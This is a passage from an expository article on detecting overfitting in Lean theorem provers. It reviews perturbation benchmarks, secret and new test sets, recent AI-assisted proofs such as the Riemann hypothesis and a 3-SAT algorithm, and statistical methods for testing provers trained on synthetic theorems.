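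Zhao and colleagues then gave several general-purpose models a complete Lean proof of the original inequality. They report that all the models continued to struggle and conclude that the weakness lies in combining known results. Their figures are more mixed. With 128 attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B proved 84% of the combined problems based on Cauchy–Schwarz, another standard inequality, compared with 32.6% without the proof, so part of the difficulty was evidently finding or formalising the original argument. On the combined AM–GM problems, however, it scored 16% with the proof and 19.2% without it.

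The team also wrote a program that combines two different inequalities into one problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 22 of 100 such problems with 128 attempts each, and the other provers that write whole proofs solved fewer than 8. The provers did at least twice as well on 50 inequalities from contests and teaching materials, which people would often find harder. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, reliably split the combined problems into their parts, so these weaknesses may be specific to small Lean provers of that period. The general-purpose models that now solve nearly all of PutnamBench would presumably do much better.

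### Training on the same kinds of change

If a prover fails on altered statements, an obvious remedy is to train it on them. A higher score afterwards could mean that the prover now handles altered statements in general, or only that it has learned the particular changes used in the test.

Zhao and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They generated 15,000 variants of the 25 AM–GM inequalities and had a language model write proofs, using the original proofs as a guide. They then trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on the roughly 8,000 proofs that Lean accepted. With 3,200 attempts, its score on the combined AM–GM problems rose from 4% to 56%. It barely improved on variants of the other 50 inequalities, which were not used in the training. The prover had learned to combine those 25 inequalities but gained little general ability to combine known results.

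Pythagoras-Prover is a less clear case. Leang and colleagues call their method for altering formal statements Augmented Lean Formalisation, or ALF. A language model writes five variants of each statement:

- a simplification
- a generalisation
- a lemma that might help to prove it
- a step from a possible proof
- a reformulation

Variants of this kind made up much of the prover's final training data. The team then varied miniF2F's test problems in the same way, also changing the numbers and variable names, and kept the two variants of each problem that differed most from the original. The resulting benchmark, MiniF2F-ALF, has 488 statements. Qwen3.6-27B wrote the training variants, and GPT-5.5 wrote the test variants from similar instructions.

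| Prover, 32 attempts | miniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |

Leang and colleagues cite the small model's smaller drop as a sign of the robustness they expect from ALF training, but their larger model had the same kind of training and the largest drop.

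The baselines also differ. The 88.1% comes from Goedel-Prover-V2's developers, while Leang and colleagues ran the prover on MiniF2F-ALF. They also ran it on the original problems and compared the provers problem by problem. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 219 of the 244 problems, including 8 that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B missed, and failed on 1 that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B must therefore have solved 212, or 86.9%, which reduces its drop to 3.3 points. By the same calculation, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 lost less than 1 point, the smallest drop of the four, without any ALF training. These results give almost no support to the claim that ALF training made the provers more robust.

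Part of each drop may come from faulty statements. The team checked that every new statement was well formed, but a well-formed statement can be false. For example, changing only the 10 to 12 in "if x + 3 = 10, then x = 7" makes it false. All four provers failed on 9.0% of the original problems and 13.9% of the altered ones, while the share that only some of them solved fell from 7.8% to 4.3%. Most of the new failures were therefore shared by all four provers, as we would expect if some of the altered statements were false or much harder. Related training data could also have given the provers the same weaknesses.

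Measuring how ALF training affects robustness would require testing the same model on MiniF2F-ALF before and after that training. The team published this comparison only for the original miniF2F.

### EvolProver

*EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did include a before-and-after comparison on altered problems. The team extended their prover's training data in three ways. EvolDomain uses a language model to transfer a theorem's logical structure to another area of mathematics, and EvolDifficulty uses one to write easier or harder versions. EvolAST works without a language model, applying seven fixed rules that preserve meaning, such as reordering the assumptions or replacing a + b with b + a.

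The team measured robustness on Ineq-Comp by dividing a prover's score on the altered problems by its score on the originals.

| Training data | Original inequalities | Altered inequalities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 43.3% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| With EvolDomain and EvolDifficulty | 50.4% | 33.1% | 65.6% |
| With all three methods | 52.2% | 34.0% | 65.2% |

The ratio rose by about 31 points, but all of the gain came before the team added EvolAST, and the ratio dipped slightly afterward. Rewriting statements in equivalent forms therefore doesn't explain the gain. This makes some sense, because Ineq-Comp tests whether a prover can combine and adapt results, and a prover doesn't learn to do either from swapping the two sides of a sum.

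The improvement looks broader than the one in Zhao and colleagues' training experiment. None of the three methods is designed to multiply two copies of an inequality, and the fully trained prover also gained 9 points on FormalMATH-Lite, a set of 425 mixed problems. But the new training proofs came from two stronger provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. The smaller model may have learned from them how to split a proof into parts, and it might have learned this without any altered statements. It would be fairer to compare it with a second model trained on proofs that the same two provers wrote for the unaltered problems.

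The ratio is also an imperfect measure of robustness because it depends on the number of attempts. In Zhao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B has a ratio of 67% with 32 attempts and 81% with 3,200.

### Three explanations for a drop

A prover may do worse on an altered statement because it memorized the original, because it depends on familiar wording, or because the new problem is harder. The experiments provide some evidence for each explanation.

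The best evidence that provers rely on memory comes from comparing the two halves of miniF2F. Developers can use the development half to tune a prover, and some train on it, as Tian and colleagues did. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B wrote proofs without reasoning first, rewriting the statements lowered its score by 7.3 points on the development half and 2.0 on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger drop to patterns the model was exposed to during its development. When the same model reasoned first, the drops were nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.5 points. Perhaps working through the problem made it rely less on remembered proofs.

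In a related experiment from *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number in written proofs of miniF2F problems and asked four provers to translate the proofs into Lean. Where the result was clear, the provers restored the original number about 90% to 95% of the time. They may have recalled it or worked it out from the rest of the proof.

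DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved some theorems only after they were rewritten. Memory of the originals can't explain this, since a model that relied on it should do best on the originals. These cases suggest that the model depends on wording, which would also explain why a prover does better when it can choose among several versions of a statement. A model could develop this dependence by practising mostly on statements written in a certain style, even if it had never seen the particular problem.

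Greater difficulty is the most likely explanation for part of the drop on MiniF2F-ALF, where nobody showed that the new statements could be proved. It matters on Ineq-Comp too, because combining two proofs takes at least one extra step, but that extra difficulty is part of what the test is meant to measure. A prover that can prove an inequality but can't use it twice lacks a skill that almost every long proof requires.

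### Why a small drop proves little

A score that barely changes when the statements are rewritten doesn't show that a prover is reasoning, because a lookup machine like Block's could achieve the same result. Before searching its stored proofs, the machine would only have to convert each statement to a standard form by renaming the variables, putting the terms in a fixed order and multiplying out the brackets. Its score would then be the same for every rewriting that this procedure could undo.

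Lean's tactics can handle some changes in how a statement is written. `ring` treats (x + 2)² and x² + 4x + 4 as the same expression, so a script that ends with `ring` may work for either version. Changing the numbers is a stricter test for memorization, but a prover can pass it with a template, such as calling `linarith` on every linear equation.

A large drop in score on altered statements that Lean has shown to be easily convertible to the originals reveals a definite weakness, even if the cause is uncertain. A small drop is less informative. It rules out only the crudest kind of memorisation, because the altered theorem usually has nearly the same proof as the original.

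## Theorems that no training set could have contained

Evaluators can use theorems whose proofs could not have been in the training data, instead of altering familiar statements. These can be problems written after the model's training ended, problems the testers keep secret, or problems nobody had solved.

| Type of problem | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Written after training | The problem or its solution was in the training data | The training data contained similar older problems |
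| Kept secret | The training data contained whatever the testers withheld | The same theorem, with a proof in words, is in a textbook |
| Open | The training data contained a proof | The proof combines known techniques, or a person supplied the main idea |

### The Putnam competition of 2025

The Putnam competition of 6 December 2025 provided twelve new problems. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor gave the company the problems as each half of the exam began. Its system, AxiomProver, proved eight of them in Lean before the exam ended and the other four afterwards. One proof took 518 minutes to generate, longer than the six hours students get for the whole exam.

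Problem A4 illustrates what a new problem can require. Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA. The task is to find the smallest k for which there are 2,025 real k × k matrices in a circle, each commuting with its two neighbours and none of the others. Axiom's mathematicians ruled out k = 2 and suspected the answer was 3, but found only separate constructions for circles of up to ten matrices.

AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto a line in three-dimensional space. Two such projections commute only if the lines are perpendicular or identical. The problem then becomes arranging 2,025 lines in a cycle so that only neighbours are perpendicular, and most of the Lean proof checks that such an arrangement exists.

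Given its date, this problem was in no training set, so AxiomProver could not have memorized a solution. But the fact about projections is ordinary linear algebra, which may have been in the training data. Putnam problems also resemble each other from year to year, so AxiomProver was in much the same position as a student who has practised on past papers.

A new exam also has few problems and quickly goes out of date. With twelve problems, chance alone can easily move a score by 14 percentage points. Axiom published its proofs in January 2026, so any model trained since then may have learned from them.

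### Secret problems

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has 100 public problems and 100 private ones, and ranks systems on the private set. Lean experts chose and formalised the problems, which are at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. A model receives each problem in words and in Lean. It can search Mathlib and run Lean code for up to 40 turns, without internet access, and can submit one proof. The table shows some of the scores on 29 October 2026.

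| System | Problems solved out of 100 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 |
| AlephProver | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | $1.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 | $0.47 |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 86 | not recorded |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16 | $0.14 |
| Inkling | 0 | $0.20 |

The lowest scores are poor measures of mathematical ability. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submitted was valid, but it usually used all 40 turns without submitting one. Inkling had the same problem.

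The high scores are good evidence that the models did not copy Lean proofs of these particular statements. But the problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams, so the training data may well contain the theorems and their proofs in ordinary prose. One private problem is a case of a result in Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook: cutting a variety with a hypersurface that doesn't contain it lowers the dimension by exactly one. A model that has learned the textbook proof doesn't have to discover why the theorem is true, but it still has to turn the proof into Lean. This is difficult, and Aristotle needed about 450 lines of supporting theory before it could prove the statement itself.

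Vals AI couldn't turn off Aristotle's web search, which may have helped it reach its score of 86 out of 100. Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it didn't search, so it must have solved 46 of the 60 on which it did. It evidently searched mostly on the problems that were hard for it.

Private problems also become less secure with use. AlephProver runs on its developer's own computers, so Vals AI had to send the problems there, and did so twice. Testing a model through a company's online service exposes the problems in a similar way. They stay out of future training data only if the companies keep them out.

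First Proof, the test of research problems that Tao recommends, withholds more. The organisers publish the human solutions to its problems, each at most 12 pages long, only after the test. In the third round, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human input. The answers were in ordinary language, so thirty experts graded them rather than Lean doing so. ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none.

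First Proof gives better evidence than ProofBench that AI systems can find new arguments, because its problems had no published proofs to learn from. But people had already solved the problems and knew that each had a short solution. Ten problems are also too few to measure a success rate precisely.

### Why lean-eval is a different test

Lean's developers run another benchmark, lean-eval, for theorems that are hard to formalise. Its problems usually aren't open, and the Lean website says the organisers prefer those with a publicly available solution in ordinary language. Outside participants submit Lean proofs, and comparator checks them. Seed Prover led an earlier version of the leaderboard with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Prover has since taken the lead with 264.

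One of the 264 is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved that any such set in ordinary space has dimension 3, even if its volume is zero. The Lean leaderboard also credits Axiom Prover with Mostow rigidity, a classic theorem in geometry, and with John Milnor's discovery of a seven-dimensional sphere with an unusual smooth structure.

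These theorems are much deeper than those in miniF2F, but a system can start from the published proof. It still has to fill in steps that specialists skip and build theory that Mathlib lacks. A high score therefore shows skill at formalising mathematics but is little evidence of whether the system could have found the argument.

The ranking is also not a controlled comparison. Comparator checks only whether a proof is correct, not how much time, money or human help went into it. The organisers usually drop problems that Aristotle can solve in a single query, which lowers its position on the leaderboard.

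### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

If a problem is open, no published proof could have guided the model. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

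On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof he developed with Claude. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. It also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, using Buzzard's four questions as criteria. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, checked the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

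Alpöge credits himself with a large part in finding the proof's direction and Claude with a larger part in completing it. He had planned to work on the problem since he was a student. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge's main example involves theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The argument needed a long chain of these lifts, and Claude suggested using about √X of them when adding up information about primes up to X. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians. He also admits that he has little mastery of part of the theory and that some of his account paraphrases Claude's summary.

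The original proof is far longer than its argument requires. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original. It proves the same five main theorems, and six kernels accepted it. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

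### A refutation without human input

The Riemann proof can't show what Claude would have done without Alpöge. An October 2026 result on 3-SAT is more informative. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work.

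Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant greater than 0. Researchers had found algorithms faster than trying every choice, but their running times still had this form.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens of text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof.

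Many papers had assumed that the hypothesis was true and used it to argue that other problems are hard, so a model that only imitated the literature would have predicted the opposite of this result.

### Whether the proofs go beyond the training distribution

These results support a simple argument that AI systems can reason in the generalisation sense:

1. The kernel accepts the proof, so the result is true.
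2. Nobody had proved it before, so the training data did not contain a proof.
3. The proof is too long and intricate to find by chance.
4. The system must therefore have used what it learned to solve a problem unlike those in its training data.

The first three steps are sound for the Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT. The fourth needs more care, because a problem can be absent from the training data and still be very similar to problems in it. For example, after training on only a few axiom orders, INT's transformer proved most new theorems with familiar orders but few with unfamiliar ones.

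How far the new proofs depart from the training data depends partly on how much they draw on published techniques. Alpöge describes the Riemann argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Theta lifts are also an established tool. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof includes a list of the published results the proof uses. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* has 92 references, on subjects as far apart as tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

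Relying on published techniques doesn't make the results routine. Human mathematicians rely on them too, and generations of them had access to Stepanov's argument without turning it into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence supports the claim that AI systems can choose and combine known methods in ways nobody had before. It doesn't establish that they can invent methods that don't closely resemble any in the literature, although few human proofs use such methods either.

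Human guidance is a serious objection to treating the Riemann proof as a measure of Claude's own ability. Choosing a promising direction may be the hardest part of such a problem, and Alpöge made at least some of those choices. The objection is much weaker for the 3-SAT result, because people did not supply the core algorithm, though they presumably chose the problem. OpenAI reported a similar result from its own model at about the same time. This makes a fluke less likely, but it may also mean that recent papers had made the solution easier to find.

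Unreported failures matter less in theorem proving than in most sciences. If a company runs a hundred drug trials and publishes only the best one, the result may be due to chance, but a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. In an earlier project on the zeta function, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, as Scientific American reported in August 2026. Anthropic had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got a weaker result about the function's zeros as a by-product. The mathematician James Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. The failures show how difficult the search was but give no reason to doubt the resulting theorem.

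Failures do matter for estimating how often a system succeeds. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the large collection of papers that Buzzard examined, all from an internal model. Readers can't work out a success rate from the collection without knowing how many problems the model attempted. Some entries may also not be successes. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, repeats OpenAI's warning that the results are at different stages of verification and that some of those without Lean proofs "could have issues".

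The systems that produced the new proofs are also very different from the small provers in most benchmark tables, which are far behind the best general-purpose models even on PutnamBench. If a large Claude model proves the Riemann hypothesis, that is no evidence that a small prover has learned general methods from two million rewritten competition problems. The small prover could still be overfitted to the generator of its training data.

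The proofs also don't settle whether synthetic theorems are good training data. If Anthropic disclosed that its models had learned mathematics mainly from synthetic theorems, the Riemann proof would be very strong evidence of transfer, but it would be irrelevant if they had learned mainly from human papers. Without that information, the proof shows only that some form of training can produce this level of skill.

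### Best results and reliable results

A proof of an open problem shows what a system can do at its best, but not how often it would solve problems of similar difficulty or whether it can be trusted with easier ones. Peak ability and reliability need separate measures. For example, a model with a 50% chance of success on each of four independent attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once but only about a 6% chance of succeeding every time.

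*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. But when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

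Part of this drop comes from compounding errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A small error rate can therefore matter in a task with many unchecked steps.

Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with AI's recent successes, including the Riemann proof. But their test is only indirect evidence about theorem proving. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, a skill a Lean prover rarely needs.

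ProofBench provides more relevant evidence. Three Claude models each solved all 100 private problems in a single run, which suggests that the best systems are now highly reliable on graduate-level exercises with known proofs. AlephProver failed only the Hartshorne problem in its first run. It failed that problem three more times with the same $75 limit, then solved it for $113 when the limit was raised to $500. The failure was due to the budget rather than to chance, and a test with only the $75 limit would have made the theorem seem beyond the system's abilities.

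Success is less consistent on research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten answers. In that round, the organisers deducted marks for wrong answers for the first time, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no correct one. A system working in Lean needs less restraint because the kernel rejects its failed proofs. With enough funding, it can make hundreds of failed attempts and still produce a reliable theorem.

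## How to test a prover for overfitting to its generator

The Riemann proof is little evidence about a small prover trained on synthetic theorems, so an evaluator who suspects overfitting has to test that prover directly. The tests should show whether its success rate falls on problems that differ from the generator's output, and by more than their difficulty can explain. Six tests can help, and they work best together because each leaves some other explanation open.

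### 1. Withhold part of the generator's range

Developers often test a prover on a random sample of generated theorems held out from training. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* points out that the usual mathematical guarantees about learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A good score on the held-out sample therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on new kinds of theorems. The sample may also contain near-copies of training problems. One simple check, mentioned in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, is to replace every coefficient with the same symbol and count how many test problems then match a training problem.

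Withholding part of the generator's range is more informative. Before training, the evaluator picks a property the generator controls, such as proof length or INT's axiom orders, and removes every theorem with certain values of it. One prover trains on the remaining theorems, and a second trains on the same number of theorems from the full range. Both then attempt new theorems from the withheld part.

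If the first prover does much worse than the second on the withheld theorems but equally well on the others, it has overfitted to the range it saw. If the two provers do about equally well, there is no sign of overfitting for that property. Without the second prover, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the withheld theorems were just harder.

The result can depend heavily on which property is used to choose the withheld problems. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs and trained small transformers to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. When they withheld the 20% of programs with the least typical structure, the model's single-attempt success rate was 18.8% on new programs inside the training region and 13.0% on the withheld ones. When they instead withheld the 20% with the least typical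 behaviour, meaning the shape of the program's graph, the rate was 13.1% on both. An evaluator who withheld only programs with unusual behaviour would have found no drop. But Voigt and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the unusual structures, so part of the first drop may be because those programs are harder.

### 2. Build a second generator

The second generator should make the same type of theorem by a different method, as Lample and Charton's forward and backward methods did for integrals. Ideally, both generators can produce the same theorems, but with different frequencies. Otherwise a prover may fail because the new theorems need an idea that was absent from its training data.

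The evaluator trains a separate prover on each generator's data, using the same amount for each, and tests every prover on new theorems from every generator. The scores below are invented.

| Training source | Test from A | Test from B | Test from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Generator B | 70% | 80% | 58% |
| A and B mixed | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Generator C | 66% | 62% | 85% |

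Reading across the first row exaggerates the problem. The prover trained on A falls from 90% to 60% on B's theorems, but even the prover trained on B gets only 80% of those, so they may be harder. Reading down a column is safer because every prover faces the same theorems. On B's theorems, training on A instead of B costs 20 points, and on A's theorems, training on B instead of A also costs 20. The average home advantage is

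[(90 − 70) + (80 − 60)] / 2 = 20 points.

This figure would be close to zero if neither prover had overfitted, even if B's theorems were much harder or A's were better training material.

The prover trained on both A and B scores within 2 points of the best prover on each, but it scores 60% on C's theorems, compared with 85% for the prover trained on C. It has learned to handle two generators but not the task in general, as happened to BERT on logic puzzles. A score of 83% on C would have been good evidence against overfitting.

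Voigt and colleagues filled in a real table of this kind by sampling from the same 7 million programs in different ways. One sample favoured varied structures and another favoured varied behaviour. On the behaviour test, the behaviour-trained model scored 30.5% and the structure-trained model 13.2%. On the structure test, the behaviour-trained model scored 10.6% and the structure-trained model 18.4%. The model trained for each test won by about 12.5 points on average, although both samples could include any program. A third model, trained on a sample that varied both properties, scored about 19% on all three tests, which was much more consistent but far below the behaviour-trained model's best score of 30.5%.

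The nearest published experiment for Lean is in *Goedel-Prover* (2025), which trained two models to translate problems into Lean, one on examples from Lean Workbook and the other on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prover trained on statements from both translators solved 57.6% of miniF2F, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% for provers trained on statements from only one translator. *Goedel-Prover* reports that a prover's success on a problem can depend on which translator wrote the statement. It does not report how each single-translator prover did on the other translator's statements, the comparison that would reveal overfitting.

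Researchers can use more than two generators. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes six for integration problems. The same group had built two of them because the original methods were poor at producing expressions of certain shapes.

### 3. Write a fresh test set of the same difficulty

Developers may also have tuned a prover to a public benchmark. To check, the evaluator can write new problems that are otherwise like the old ones. If the prover does worse on the new set, and people find both sets equally hard, its score on the old set was probably inflated.

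Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular collection of school word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. People wrote the new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Out of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 survived the checks for quality and similarity. The team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, then compared the two sets in three more ways:

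- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two older language models, whose training data came from before GSM8k existed, scored about the same on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on GSM1k's new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on them, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so an overfit model could do more than recite answers.

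Memorising the test questions explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral called Math-Shepherd, did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded its reasoning steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this process leaked the correct chains of reasoning without the questions. A prover that had overfitted to its generator could show a similar drop even if its training data contained no copies of the test problems.

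Formal proofs don't seem to have an equally careful equivalent yet. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) formalised the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after every model in its system had finished training. That rules out copying, but the competition has only six problems, and nobody matched their difficulty to an older set. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) used AI agents to prove in Lean all the theorems from VeriContest, a public benchmark about proving Rust programs correct. The benchmark's published proofs are for a different tool, Verus, and no Lean proofs of the theorems existed. The agents therefore could not have copied a Lean proof, but they may still have learned the main ideas from the Verus proofs.

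A new version of miniF2F would need the same mix of subjects and contests as the original, and people would have to solve samples from both sets. It would also need an audit, because faulty statements like those Ammanamanchi and colleagues found can create or hide a gap in scores. The safest practice is to prove every new statement in Lean before using it, as Ospanov and colleagues did for their repaired miniF2F.

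Current provers are a poor tool for matching the difficulty of problem collections. *FMC* (2025) compares several Lean collections by running the same three provers on each. This is quick, but if the provers had overfitted to one collection, that collection would look easier than it was. Automatic tactics avoid this problem because they don't learn from benchmarks.

### 4. Vary the amount of synthetic data

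If synthetic theorems teach a general skill, adding more of them should help with problems unlike the generator's as well as similar ones. A developer can train versions of a prover on, say, zero, half a million, one million and two million synthetic theorems, while keeping total training the same. The developer then gives each version a near test, such as new theorems from the generator, and a far one, such as software verification. If near scores keep rising while far scores level off or fall, the extra data is making the prover more specialised. If both keep rising, overfitting is a poor explanation for the gains.

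Percentage points can mislead here because a prover at 90% has little room to improve. Odds are a fairer measure. Rises from 50% to 60% and from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds of success by about 1.5.

Results from *Goedel-Prover* suggest what specialisation looks like. The table compares an older prover, which wrote the first round of training proofs, with two versions of Goedel-Prover from the sixth round. NuminaTest is a random sample of the team's own translated competition problems, so it is the test closest to the training data. ProofNet, which contains undergraduate exercises, is the furthest from it.

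| Prover | NuminaTest | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 53.6% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, sixth round | 59.2% | 56.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with Mathlib proofs added to training | 58.8% | 54.1% | 15.6% |

Training on translated competition problems was associated with higher scores on both competition tests and a lower score on ProofNet, which tests undergraduate mathematics. Adding human-written proofs from Mathlib partly reversed the drop. Each change on ProofNet is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the older prover differs in other ways too. But across many training rounds and settings, the team found that ProofNet scores tended to fall when miniF2F scores rose. In another experiment, scores rose with the number of training statements, but the team reports only the average over the three tests, which hides any difference between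 the competition tests and ProofNet.

Synthetic data can also help a prover on problems unlike the synthetic ones. Wu, Jiang and colleagues report that when OpenAI's GPT-f team generated 1% of its training theorems with INT's method, the prover completed 2.3% more proofs in Metamath. *PhysProver* (2026) reports a milder result for a DeepSeek prover trained further on physics theorems. Its overall miniF2F score stayed about the same or rose slightly, with gains on school-competition exercises and a drop on the harder AIME problems. The new training evidently did little damage, but the AIME group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

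### 5. Relate success to distance from the training data

An evaluator with access to the training data can find the training statement most similar to each test problem and measure the distance between them, for example with the embeddings that developers use to filter out copies. An overfitted prover should do best on the problems closest to a training statement.

Unusual problems are often hard as well as distant, so it isn't enough to compare the average distance of solved and unsolved problems. A standard way to separate the two effects is to fit the equation

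log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × distance − c × difficulty,

where p is the chance that the prover solves the problem. The measure of difficulty should come from a source that has not learned from the generator, such as contest results or the success rate of the model before its synthetic training. A value of b clearly above zero counts as evidence of overfitting, because the prover then does worse on more distant problems of equal difficulty. A value near zero counts against it, but only if some of the test problems really are distant.

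When Voigt and colleagues tested models outside their main training distribution, the programs the models solved were, as expected, closer on average to a training example than the ones they failed. On a test where nearly every program was close to a training example, distance made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the models were interpolating between known examples rather than composing solutions from basic principles. That may be right, but they did not control for difficulty, and rare programs could be harder for any method.

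*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows why the control matters. It tested whether models recognised 347 true theorems as true after training on altered theorems, including altered versions of 150 of the 347. Before this training, the base model scored 30.7% on those 150 and 24.4% on the rest, so the training could not have caused that 6-point gap. The trained models had gaps of 9 to 16 points. Only the increase over the base model's gap, roughly 3 to 10 points, could be due to memorisation.

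### 6. Fix the budget and run a solver that doesn't learn

Every comparison above needs two controls. The first is a solver that has learned nothing from the generator, such as Lean's `grind` or a fixed list of tactics. Suppose a prover's score falls from 90% to 80% on a fresh test. If `grind`'s score also falls, from 32% to 20%, the new problems are probably harder, as with `tidy` on LeanDojo's two splits. If `grind` stays at 32%, overfitting becomes more likely. This control is imperfect because a problem that is hard for a tactic may be easy for a person or a language model.

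The second control is to give every prover the same number of attempts, the same limit on output length and the same version of Lean. It helps to report scores for both a small and a large number of attempts. In *Goedel-Prover*, reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F score from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. Average use of `try`, a command that lets a script continue after a tactic fails, also rose from 1.5 to 5.2 times per proof. The team saw this as overfitting to patterns in how proofs are written. The prover had apparently learned to repeat its most common kinds of proof more often, and gained little ability to find new ones.

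### How large a gap has to be

A prover that solves 90% of 244 problems would probably get a slightly different score on another 244 of the same kind. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 244) = 1.9 percentage points,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points. When the prover takes two separate tests of this size, both scores vary, and the margin for the difference is about 5.3 points. A fall from 90% to 86% therefore proves very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 85%, an evaluator would need nearly 700 problems in each set.

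Published margins are often smaller because they measure a different kind of variation. *Goedel-Prover* reports a miniF2F score of 57.6%, plus or minus 0.7 points, which presumably reflects how much the score varies when the same prover retries the same problems. The margin for a new set of similar problems would be about 6 points.

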